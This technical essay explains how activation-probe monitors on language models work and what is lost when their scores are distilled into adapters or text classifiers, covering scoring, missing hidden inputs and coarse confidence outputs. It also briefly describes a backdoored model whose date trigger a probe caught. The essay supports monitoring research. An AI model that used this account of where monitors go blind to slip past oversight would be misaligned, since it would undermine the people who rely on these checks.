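# What is lost when an activation probe's signal is distilled into weights

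## Activation probes, distillation and how monitors are scored

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state as the model processes text and estimates whether some property holds, such as whether a request is for help with a cyberattack or whether the answer being written is wrong. Companies use probes to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the cyberattack probes that Google DeepMind put into the public versions of its Gemini model.

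An engineer can also run a probe over a large set of texts, record its scores, and fine-tune the monitored model or train a separate classifier to reproduce them. The probe then no longer needs to be run. Few experiments have compared a running probe with its own distilled copy, so much of the following discussion of losses and gains relies on related experiments, which studied probes alone or models trained on some other signal.

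### Tokens, layers and the linear probe

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of layer ℓ in a transformer, the design behind today's chat models, as a sum:

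h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}))

Attn, short for attention, brings in information from other positions in the text. MLP is a small network that transforms each position on its own. Each layer adds the results to a running total, and an activation is that total for one token at one layer. It is a vector, usually of several thousand numbers. A model with 36 layers that reads a thousand tokens computes 36,000 activations.

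A linear probe works at one chosen layer and computes

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length that gives every entry of h a weight, and b is a constant. The score s can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 so that it reads as a probability, and the monitor raises a flag if the probability exceeds a threshold. Since a text has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for pooling them, and the plainest rule averages the token scores.

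To train a probe, an engineer collects texts labelled, say, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, runs them through the model, saves the activations at the chosen layer, and uses an optimiser to adjust w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that training takes a few hundred labelled examples, and that running the probe takes one matrix multiplication per input. Getting good labels takes the most effort. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) built probes for harassment and violence from 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, as described in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They note that asking a model whether a passage contains violence needs no labels but takes extra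 computation on every passage.

The technique goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached probes to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many points without influencing what they measure. In ResNet-50, one of these networks, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at a deep layer. A deep layer cannot hold more information about a picture than the picture itself, but it holds that information in a form a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of image data in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person could not interpret it quickly enough to escape. Something similar may apply to a monitor that reads only a transcript. The text and the model's weights together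 determine the activations, and therefore the probe's score, but a text classifier may have no practical way to compute that score.

How much this matters depends on what the probe detects. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about a property, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by detecting some other feature that correlates with the property. Vocabulary is one likely example. In most collections of harmful requests, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the harmful and harmless prompts use visibly different words, so a classifier that reads only the prompt does almost as well as the probe, which may only be detecting keywords. Replacing such a probe with a text classifier would probably lose little.

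Barez and colleagues recount a case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) that looks quite different. The researchers had a model with a hidden backdoor, which behaved normally until the prompt gave the year as 2024. They set w to the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of generic prompts, one in which the assistant answered yes to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and one in which it answered no. None of the probe's training examples contained the trigger, yet the probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. Nothing in those examples would have trained a text classifier to respond to a date.

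### Teacher scores, hard and graded

Distillation trains one system, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which used the method to transfer what large networks had learned to smaller ones. When the teacher is a probe, the teacher score is the number the probe assigns to a text.

An engineer can pass that score on whole or cut down. A hard label keeps only the side of the threshold on which the score fell. A graded target keeps the number itself. Suppose a probe gives one request 0.97 and another 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, both become a hard label of 1, and nothing in the student's training data marks the second request as nearly a toss-up. The usual training loss makes the consequence exact. For a teacher score q and a student's probability p, the cross-entropy

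−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

is smallest when p equals q. A graded target of 0.55 therefore pulls the student towards 0.55, where a hard label pushes it towards 1.

Graded targets can carry a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits and a smaller one that made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's graded outputs, it made 74. A probe can't provide all of this benefit, because some of it came from having ten digits to choose among. The large network's outputs showed which wrong digits an image resembled, so one 2 might score slightly as a 3 and another slightly as a 7. A probe that answers a single yes-or-no question can only give a degree of yes or no for each text or token.

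The targets also need to vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state a confidence that matched how often its repeated answers agreed. The planned training set excluded questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the targets varied too little and the experiment failed. A later run that included 893 of these questions in a set of 2,000 succeeded. These targets came from agreement between answers, not from a probe, but an engineer who filters a probe's scores before training could have the same problem.

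### A live probe, an adapter, a reader of text

Many students are LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold about 131,000 in total. Training changes only B and A. Afterwards an engineer can merge the adapter into W₀, or keep it separate and load, swap or remove it as needed.

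A live probe, by contrast, runs on the deployed model's activations during the forward pass it scores (one pass of the text through the model's layers). It outputs a number, at every token if the operator wants.

An adapter on the monitored model makes the model output the verdict itself, and its effect on the model's activations depends on when it is switched on. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, keep the adapter off while the model responds to the user. They then switch it on, append a question about the model's behaviour, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The conversation therefore runs on unchanged weights, and the adapter works from the internal states the conversation produced. They trained on labels of the model's behaviour rather than a probe's scores, so their monitors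 are an example of this setup but not of distillation. If an engineer instead merges the adapter into the weights or leaves it on throughout, the activations during the conversation change too, including those the original probe was trained on.

The remaining form is a separate classifier that reads only text. Oldfield and colleagues note that using a second language model to read conversations between users and models is already common. For distillation, the classifier is trained to predict the teacher probe's scores from the transcript, without access to the monitored model's activations.

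### Scoring a monitor

The table lists eight imaginary requests, four of them harmful. A probe gives each request a score s, which the sigmoid turns into a probability. The last two columns show the effect of multiplying every score by three.

| Request | Truth | s | σ(s) | 3s | σ(3s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 2.0 | 0.88 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| B | harmful | 1.5 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| C | harmless | 1.0 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
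| D | harmful | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| E | harmless | −0.5 | 0.38 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| F | harmful | −1.0 | 0.27 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| G | harmless | −1.5 | 0.18 | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| H | harmless | −2.0 | 0.12 | −6.0 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5 on the original probabilities, the monitor flags A, B, C and D. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 25% because it flags one of the four (C). The false negative rate, the share of harmful cases it misses, is also 25% because it misses one of the four (F). If the threshold is raised to 0.75, the monitor no longer flags C or D. The false positive rate drops to zero, but the false negative rate doubles to 50% because the monitor now misses D as well as F.

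AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. The table has four harmful and four harmless requests, which make 16 pairs. A and B score above all four harmless requests, D scores above E, G and H, and F scores above only G and H. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

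Calibration is a matter of whether the probabilities mean what they say. If a monitor gives 0.7 to a large number of requests, about 70% of them should turn out harmful. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts cases into bins by probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |observed frequency in bin b − average probability in bin b|

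Two bins are enough for eight cases. In the bin above 0.5, the original probabilities average 0.763, and three of the four requests (0.75) are harmful. In the bin below 0.5, they average 0.237, and one of the four requests (0.25) is harmful. The gap in each bin is about 0.013, so the ECE is also about 0.013, which is very low.

Tripling the scores does not change the ranking of the requests, so the AUROC stays at 0.81. The error rates at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same, because no score crosses zero. But the average probability is now 0.94 in the upper bin and 0.06 in the lower one, with the same requests in each, so the ECE rises to 0.19. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor flags nothing under the original probabilities but flags A, B and the harmless C after tripling.

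In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found the same split between ranking and calibration in a language model trained to forecast world events. They compared a probe's estimate that a forecast was right with the confidence the model stated in words. The AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the stated confidence was 93%, the model was right 70% of the time.

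Bad calibration is much easier to fix than bad ranking. Dividing the tripled scores by three restores the original table, and temperature scaling works the same way, using a divisor fitted to labelled examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this was often the most effective correction. But this kind of rescaling cannot move F above C. A student that matches its probe's AUROC but not its ECE may therefore need only a small correction, whereas one that has lost AUROC confuses some cases that the probe separated.

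### Why distil a probe at all

An auditor can run a text classifier distilled from a probe without access to the model's internals. Outsiders who use a model through a commercial interface usually get only text, which is enough for the classifier but not for the probe. This is usually a better reason to distill a probe than saving compute, since a live probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Either the developer must still produce the teacher scores, or the outsider must probe an open model as a stand-in. In the second case, the scores describe the stand-in's computation rather than that of the model under audit.

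Even a company that owns the model may find a live probe awkward to run. The probe needs the activations of a particular layer during the forward pass, and serving software that returns only tokens has no hook for reading them. Adding one means changing code that handles every request. An adapter only adds weights, and a text classifier can run on a separate machine. This reason for distilling a probe is an engineering argument based on how probes work and isn't supported by an experiment.

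Some users want the verdict in words, but models are often bad at giving it without extra training. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested five models on the security of Python code. Probes on the models' activations were right 72% to 77% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 49% to 52% of the time, close to chance. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) reports a similar gap for confidence. In seven of eight models, probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, yet the models' stated confidence averaged 95% to 99%. As a remedy, the paper tests distillation in the strict sense, training a LoRA adapter with a probe's graded scores as targets so that the model learns to state them.

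Finally, a probe is less portable than a text classifier, because its weights refer to the coordinates of one model's activations. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint (a saved stage of a model's training) degrades when applied to another. An operator can run a text classifier on any model's output, though its judgements may not stay accurate for a new model. An adapter is no more portable than a probe, because its B and A were fitted to one particular W₀.

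## When a probe can be moved into weights without loss

A probe is made of weights, like a language model, and a linear probe has few of them. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) counts one parameter per entry of the activation, or a few thousand at most. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a larger probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, with about 350,000 parameters. It combines activations from selected layers, updates a running summary u at every token, and then applies the usual linear formula, s = w·u + b.

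A live probe calculates its score directly from the activation, whereas distillation trains a student to reproduce that score through whatever computation it learns. For one kind of probe, though, an engineer can skip the training and copy the probe's weights into the model.

### An extra row in the output matrix

After its last layer, a language model takes two more steps before it chooses a token. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe them for nearly all current models. The model first normalises the final activation, which rescales the vector to a standard length, and then multiplies the result by an output matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. If h is the normalised state and w_t is the row for token t, the product

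z_t = w_t·h

is that token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing e^(z_t) by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens.

A logit therefore has the same form as a linear probe's score. An engineer who has trained a probe w on h can append w to the output matrix as an extra row, and the model will then output w·h at every position. Adding b afterwards gives the probe's score exactly, and averaging over tokens works as before. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) uses the open model Qwen3-VL-4B as an example. That model's output matrix has 151,936 rows of 2,560 numbers, or about 389 million in total, so the probe's 2,560 would be a tiny addition.

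Adding the new row does not change the other logits, because the model computes each one separately. Rows can also be removed for the same reason. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a small safety classifier that needs only 20 of its 128,000 output tokens. Its developers deleted the rows for the other tokens, which cut the output matrix from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000 without affecting the rest of the model.

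The engineer has to read the new logit before the softmax. As Finlayson and colleagues note, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2 in one text and 12 in another could give the same probability. Including the new row in the softmax would also take probability away from real tokens, and the model might sample the new token. If the serving software returns only log-probabilities, adding a second row of zeros solves the first problem. Its logit is always 0, so the difference between the two rows' log-probabilities is w·h.

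Even the extra row may be unnecessary. The difference between any two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, (w_i − w_j)·h, which is a linear function of h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that about as many of these differences as h has entries determine h up to a fixed linear transformation. Nazir and colleagues used 100 extra tokens because some rows nearly duplicate others. Any linear probe on h is therefore a weighted sum of the differences. An outside auditor could fit those weights without seeing h if the commercial interface returned enough log-probabilities, which the paper estimates at around 4,600 per position for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper uses the method to reconstruct hidden prompts, so its use for probing is an inference from the algebra.

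All of this requires a probe trained on the normalised state h. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) describes linear safety classifiers trained on the last layer's activations in four open models. If a probe of this kind reads the activation x before normalisation, the appended row gives a slightly different score from the probe's. Normalisation divides x by its size r, so w·x becomes w·x/r, and because r varies from token to token, two texts could change places in the ranking. Retraining the probe on h solves this.

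The same algebra applies when an adapter learns to answer a monitoring question. If the softmax covers only "yes" and "no", as in one of the classifiers de Senneville and colleagues define, the probability of "yes" is σ((w_yes − w_no)·h). This is a linear probe whose direction was fixed by the model's earlier training. Probe training would fit that direction and leave h unchanged, whereas an adapter on the inner layers leaves w_yes and w_no unchanged and changes h until they give the right answer.

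### Probes on middle layers

Most monitoring probes read an earlier layer. The standard linear probe in Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, for example, sits 80% of the way through the model. Every later layer adds something to the running total, so at the last layer L, before normalisation,

w·h_L = w·h_ℓ + w·(everything the later layers added)

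An output row made from w matches the original score only if those additions cancel out along w. A different row could match it if the later layers together were a fixed linear map that preserved the probe's direction, but they aren't. De Senneville and colleagues tested such a linear approximation on models that answer questions about images, replacing the language model's entire computation with a single linear map estimated from a small set of pictures. When choosing among four colours, the linear version was right 72.5% of the time and the full model 90.0%.

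To get an exact score from a middle layer, an engineer has to route it past the later layers on a separate path. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes small classifiers that are attached to a frozen model and run in the same forward pass that generates the text. On ToxicChat, a collection of user messages, the best classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic messages caught, of 84.5. A method that reused only the model's output logits scored 77.8. The best classifier had about 35 million parameters, so its size may explain some of the gap.

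A side path is still a live probe. Its weights may be in the same file as the model's, and its score may come back with the generated tokens, but the software still has to multiply w by h_ℓ during the forward pass being scored. An operator who can't run that step needs a distilled student model.

### Why text can be enough in principle

Since the monitored model's weights and its full input determine the score, a student that receives the same input could compute the same number, given enough capacity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a general form of this for BERT, an early language model. They used mutual information, I(T; S), which measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. Processing S cannot increase it, so for a sentence S and any property T,

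I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

They also assumed that two different sentences never produce identical activations. The activations then identify the sentence, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of this assumption for the transformers behind today's chat models. Under standard training, two different prompts give different final-token activations with probability one. They found no identical activations in billions of comparisons across six models, though a designer could force a match, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

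The simplest student that loses nothing is a second copy of the monitored model with the probe attached. Oldfield and colleagues did something close to this to make their experiments easier to run. They recorded conversations, fed the same tokens through the model again, and trained monitors on the recomputed activations. In Qwen3-14B, the only model on which they tested this shortcut, these monitors did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on activations from the original run. A student like this takes as much compute to run as the model it monitors.

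Replays differ by tiny rounding errors. Serving software processes requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran sentiment and spam probes on three models under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. When both runs used the same prompt, 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. A student can hardly be expected to match a probe more closely than the probe's own runs match each other, but this limit is very mild.

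Rounding errors matter more for generated text, because they can make the model choose a different word. In Khatri's runs, 12.9% of verdicts changed when the generated tokens diverged, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% when they matched. So a student needs the model's original response, and one regenerated from the same prompt may not be good enough.

Theoretical equality is also a poor guide to how hard the score is to learn. Pimentel and colleagues found this when they trained classifiers to label parts of speech in eleven languages, some from BERT's activations and some from fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. In theory BERT's activations contain at least as much information, but in six of the languages the fastText classifiers left less uncertainty about the labels (0.23 bits against 0.36 in Turkish) because the training data were finite. *A Bayesian Framework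 for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) adds this limit to the theory by using a measure of information that accounts for limited data and an imperfect model. Processing can increase information measured this way.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses a related idea, usable information, which counts only what a given family of models can extract. It measures how much usable information an activation adds beyond a baseline. An operator deciding whether to replace a live probe would naturally take the text as the baseline and the student models they can afford to run as the family.

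### When the student's input is incomplete

The argument from determinism fails if the student doesn't receive everything that shaped the activations. The developer may leave a hidden system prompt or the model's reasoning out of the stored transcript. The student may also see only the user's request, even though the probe scored the response. The request doesn't determine the response, because the model samples its words at random.

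Someone can also change the activations directly. After the text was settled, Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to one of Qwen3-14B's activations, with a plus or minus sign chosen at random. Their adapters learned to identify the sign from the model's internal states, whereas a classifier of any size reading the transcript could only guess.

The cost of missing input has an exact form. Let z be what the student sees, f(z) its output and m(z) = E[s | z] the average teacher score over all cases that look like z to the student. The student's error on one case is

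s − f(z) = (s − m(z)) + (m(z) − f(z))

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. For any given z, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term disappears:

E[(s − f(z))²] = E[Var(s | z)] + E[(m(z) − f(z))²]

Better training can reduce the last term to zero, and the student then outputs m(z). The variance term stays the same however the student is trained, because it measures how much the score varies among cases the student can't tell apart. If z determines s, this variance is zero and a perfect copy is possible. Cross-entropy on graded targets has the same optimum, which is the average target among the cases that share z.

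Suppose four cases are equally common. The probe sees the system prompt and the student does not.

| Case | Request | Hidden system prompt | Probe's score | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan this server for open ports | The user is on the security team | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Scan this server for open ports | The user is an outside guest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Explain what a firewall does | The user is on the security team | 0.1 | 0.1 |
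| 4 | Explain what a firewall does | The user is an outside guest | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best student gives both scan requests 0.5 and is off by 0.3 each time. Its squared error is 0.09 on each of those two cases and zero on the others, which averages to 0.045 over all the cases. A less trained student that gave both scan requests 0.6 would have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.04 on them, and its average over all the cases would be 0.05. Of that, 0.045 comes from the missing prompt, and further training could remove the remaining 0.005.

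If only case 2 is harmful, the probe ranks it above all three harmless cases and has an AUROC of 1. The student ranks it above cases 3 and 4 but ties it with case 1. A tie counts as half, so the student's AUROC is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. No threshold lets the student flag the guest without also flagging the security team. But the student's score of 0.5 for scan requests is perfectly calibrated, since one of the two is harmful, so a calibration check on those requests would not detect the problem.

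### Four sources of loss

A student can fall short of its probe in four ways, two of which are missing input and coarse targets. For example, hard labels at a threshold of 0.5 don't train a student to score case 1 above the firewall questions, even if its input includes the system prompt.

A student may also lack the capacity or data to learn the function. A probe 80% of the way through a model uses the results of all the layers below it, and a small text classifier has to approximate that computation from scratch. A lack of data should be easier to fix, because the probe can easily score any amount of unlabelled text, but the texts still have to resemble those the student will be used on.

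The fourth source arises only when training alters the monitored model. The teacher scores were computed from activations under the old weights. A merged or always-on adapter changes those activations, so the original probe might now score the same text differently. The student would then accurately reproduce scores that no longer apply to the updated model.

### Copies of copies

Many probes are themselves trained on the outputs of a larger model. Alfano and colleagues trained the Iris probe entirely on labels from language models. One model divides each conversation into chunks, and a judge then answers a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, following more than one branch when it is uncertain. A chunk gets a label only if every branch leads to the same verdict. The training set has more than a million labelled chunks. Bakker and Louizos likewise trained some of their probes on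 the verdicts of a text classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B.

A student distilled from a probe like this can inherit the probe's mistakes as well as the judge's. Using the probe would do no harm if its score always equalled the average of the judge's labels for texts with the same activations. Averaging those scores over the student's inputs would then give the same target as averaging the judge's labels directly. Real probes only approximate that average, and they are probably least reliable on borderline cases, many of which the Iris procedure leaves unlabelled. The probe still scores these cases, and the student is trained on the scores with no indication that the judge never labelled them.

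An engineer could avoid the second generation by training the student on the judge's labels. The main reason to use the probe instead is that it can score a large collection of text with far less compute than a judge that needs several model calls per chunk. The case for keeping such a probe running is also weaker than it first appears. The judge based its labels on the text, so the text must contain what a capable enough reader needs to reproduce them. This reasoning does not apply to the backdoor probe of MacDiarmid and colleagues, because no text judge had labelled the behaviour it detected.

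## Loss of resolution from a graded score to a stated verdict

A student model can receive all the information the probe had and still give a coarser answer. A monitor's resolution is how finely its output separates cases. Resolution by degree is the number of levels of risk or doubt it distinguishes, and resolution by position is how precisely it locates the text that triggered the alarm. A probe's score can take almost any value and can change at every token, whereas a model that answers "yes" or "no" about a finished conversation distinguishes only two levels and doesn't show which part of the text triggered the alarm.

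### Training a model to state its probe's score

The most direct evidence on this loss of resolution comes from *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, in which Jon-Paul Cacioli trained language models to state the scores of probes on their own activations. The probes estimated whether the model's answer to a question was right. Cacioli used eight models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and three question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (science).

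A linear probe is first trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. It then scores a set of answers, and these graded scores become the confidence targets. Next, a LoRA adapter is trained so that the model states the target as its own confidence. The adapter changes only the key and output matrices of attention and the three MLP matrices. After training, an operator can read the confidence from the number the model writes or from the probabilities it gives to each possible confidence token.

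The probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in all but one of the models. After training, the stated confidence of the models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probes' discrimination. The 70-billion-parameter model was harder to train and needed two stages, after which its confidence closed 66% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.797 when read from the token probabilities. On GSM8K, confidence read the same way had an average AUROC of 0.862 over ten training runs, higher than the probe's. The student's AUROC was 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA, two other collections of factual questions.

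A figure above 100% is possible because AUROC compares the student with the right answers, not with the probe. A linear probe can only separate the activations it reads with one flat boundary. The adapter changes many layers and can use information that the boundary misses, and training on thousands of scores may average out some of the probe's errors. A matching AUROC does not show that the student has reproduced the probe, because two monitors can be equally accurate overall and wrong about different answers. An operator who wants to replace a particular probe would also need to check how closely the two scores agree case by case.

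### Written numbers and token probabilities

Cacioli found that the token probabilities gave a usable signal even where the written confidence failed. Part of the reason is that a written number doesn't show how likely the model was to write it. Suppose a model can only write "50" or "90", and normally writes the more likely of the two. If it gives "90" a probability of 0.6 for one answer and 0.9 for another, it writes "90" both times, but the averages weighted by probability are 74 and 86.

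Standard fine-tuning can make this worse, because it treats a confidence number as a word. If the target is "95", the loss penalises "94" as heavily as "5". For example, suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, and the target is 95 for 55% of them and 5 for the rest. A student that outputs a single number and trains on squared error would learn to output the average, 54.5. A student that trains on tokens learns to give "95" a probability of 0.55 and "5" a probability of 0.45, so it writes "95", the more likely token, for every question in the group. Averaging the two numbers, weighted by their token probabilities, still gives 54.5.

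A different loss can put the graded value into the text itself. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a method that reads the model's probabilities over a fixed set of confidence tokens and trains on what it calls a tokenised Brier score. If p_k is the probability of the token for confidence c_k, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

Σ p_k (c_k − z)²

Over a group of answers of which 55% are right, this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available value nearest to 0.55, so the most likely token is also the best estimate. *ConfTuner* uses the truth of the answer as the target z, but an engineer could use a probe's score instead, and the best token would then be the one nearest to the average score.

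How much this loss matters depends on who needs the verdict. An operator who controls the serving software can read the token probabilities, and an outsider can do so if the commercial interface returns them. Other outsiders see only the text the model writes.

### A student with two answers

Cacioli's earlier study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, shows how far the written signal can collapse. It used repeated sampling as the teacher instead of a probe, so it bears on probe distillation only by analogy. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The model got all ten right on 963 questions and all ten wrong on 729, leaving only 308 in between.

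The planned run, which dropped the questions the model usually got wrong, lowered the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509. The second run kept those questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control run with the same targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from fine-tuning itself. But the student from the second run stated either 5% or 95% on 992 of the 1,000 test questions.

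| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 384 | 114 |
| 5% | 494 | 110 | 384 |

These four counts are enough to rebuild the AUROC. The student gave 95% to 384 of the 494 right answers, a share of T = 0.777, and to 114 of the 498 wrong answers, a share of F = 0.229. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random. The right answer has the higher confidence with probability T(1 − F), and the two tie with probability TF + (1 − T)(1 − F). A tie counts as half, so

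AUROC = T(1 − F) + ½[TF + (1 − T)(1 − F)] = (1 + T − F)/2 = (1 + 0.777 − 0.229)/2 = 0.774

The student ranks about 60% of such pairs correctly and 5% in the wrong order, and the remaining 35% are ties. Most of its shortfall from a perfect score therefore comes from ties.

The ties also limit an operator's ability to choose which answers to review. Suppose reviewers have time to check 100 of the 1,000 answers and want the most doubtful ones. The student marks 494 answers at 5%, with nothing to distinguish among them. With a graded score, the operator could select the 100 lowest-scoring answers.

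Cacioli reports a "compression loss" of about 22.5%, because the student's AUROC of 0.774 is 77.5% of the teacher's 0.999. This understates the loss, since a coin flip scores 0.5. Measured above chance, the student kept 0.274 of the teacher's 0.499, a loss of about 45%. However, the teacher was unusually strong because it counted right answers, which requires an answer key that no monitor has when it is running. A linear probe on the middle layer of the same model, before fine-tuning, had an AUROC of 0.837, which is a more realistic standard for the student.

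The same question of scale applies to the recovery figures for the probe-trained students. If the 91% is also a ratio of raw AUROCs, the student of a probe at 0.76 would score 0.69 and keep 74% of the probe's margin over chance. The student of a probe at 0.88 would keep 79%. If the 91% is instead a share of the margin, the student loses only 9% of it. On either reading, the figures above 100% mean the student beat the probe.

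AUROC is also a poor guide to how many levels a student uses. Over six training runs each, the probe-trained students averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. Each model's scores were stable, with spreads of 0.011 to 0.022. The Gemma student, which outputs only two values, scored 0.774, slightly more than Mistral's average. An operator who needs graded scores should also look at a histogram of the student's outputs for each training run.

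The Gemma result has other limits. Cacioli changed the design after the planned run failed, and tested only one model with one random seed. The fine-tuned model also answered fewer trivia questions correctly (49.7%, down from 57.2%), so its confidence refers to a somewhat different set of answers from the base model's.

### Keeping the middle of the scale

Models tend to use only part of the confidence scale even before they are trained on it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and both wrong and right answers clustered near the top of the scale.

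Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, did not remove the clustering. The model learns only from the confidence values it produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value shrinks in proportion to the probability that the model states it, so training hardly changes the probability of a value the model almost never states. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

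Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on graded targets before reinforcement learning. For each problem they sampled 50 answers and set the target for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the problem and the result for that answer, 1 or 0. A right answer to a problem the model solves 40% of the time gets a target of 0.7, and a wrong one gets 0.2. The model solved many problems every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, and the researchers drew equal numbers of training examples for each target value to compensate. They also trained on the reasoning only where the answer was right, so that the model would learn to state low confidence in its errors without learning to make them. Across five reinforcement learning methods, starting from this fine-tuned model improved calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

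An engineer distilling a probe could use the same two steps, though none of these studies tried them with probe scores. A probe's probabilities may be less bunched near 0 and 1, because a linear score rises gradually with distance from the boundary. If most of them are still near 0 and 1, dividing the linear scores by a constant greater than 1 before the sigmoid spreads the probabilities out without changing their order. The student then learns the rescaled probabilities, and the operator can undo the rescaling afterwards.

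Even a score with 101 levels can be too coarse to set a threshold precisely. Alfano and colleagues compared their Iris probe with Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text and returned a whole number from 0 to 100. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 1% of 3,846 harmless conversations, or 38. Iris flagged 38 and Kimi K3 flagged 23. Many conversations shared the same Kimi K3 score, so lowering its threshold to the next score would have exceeded the limit. Kimi K3 therefore had to use a stricter threshold than the limit required, and stricter thresholds catch fewer harmful conversations.

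### Ranking without calibration

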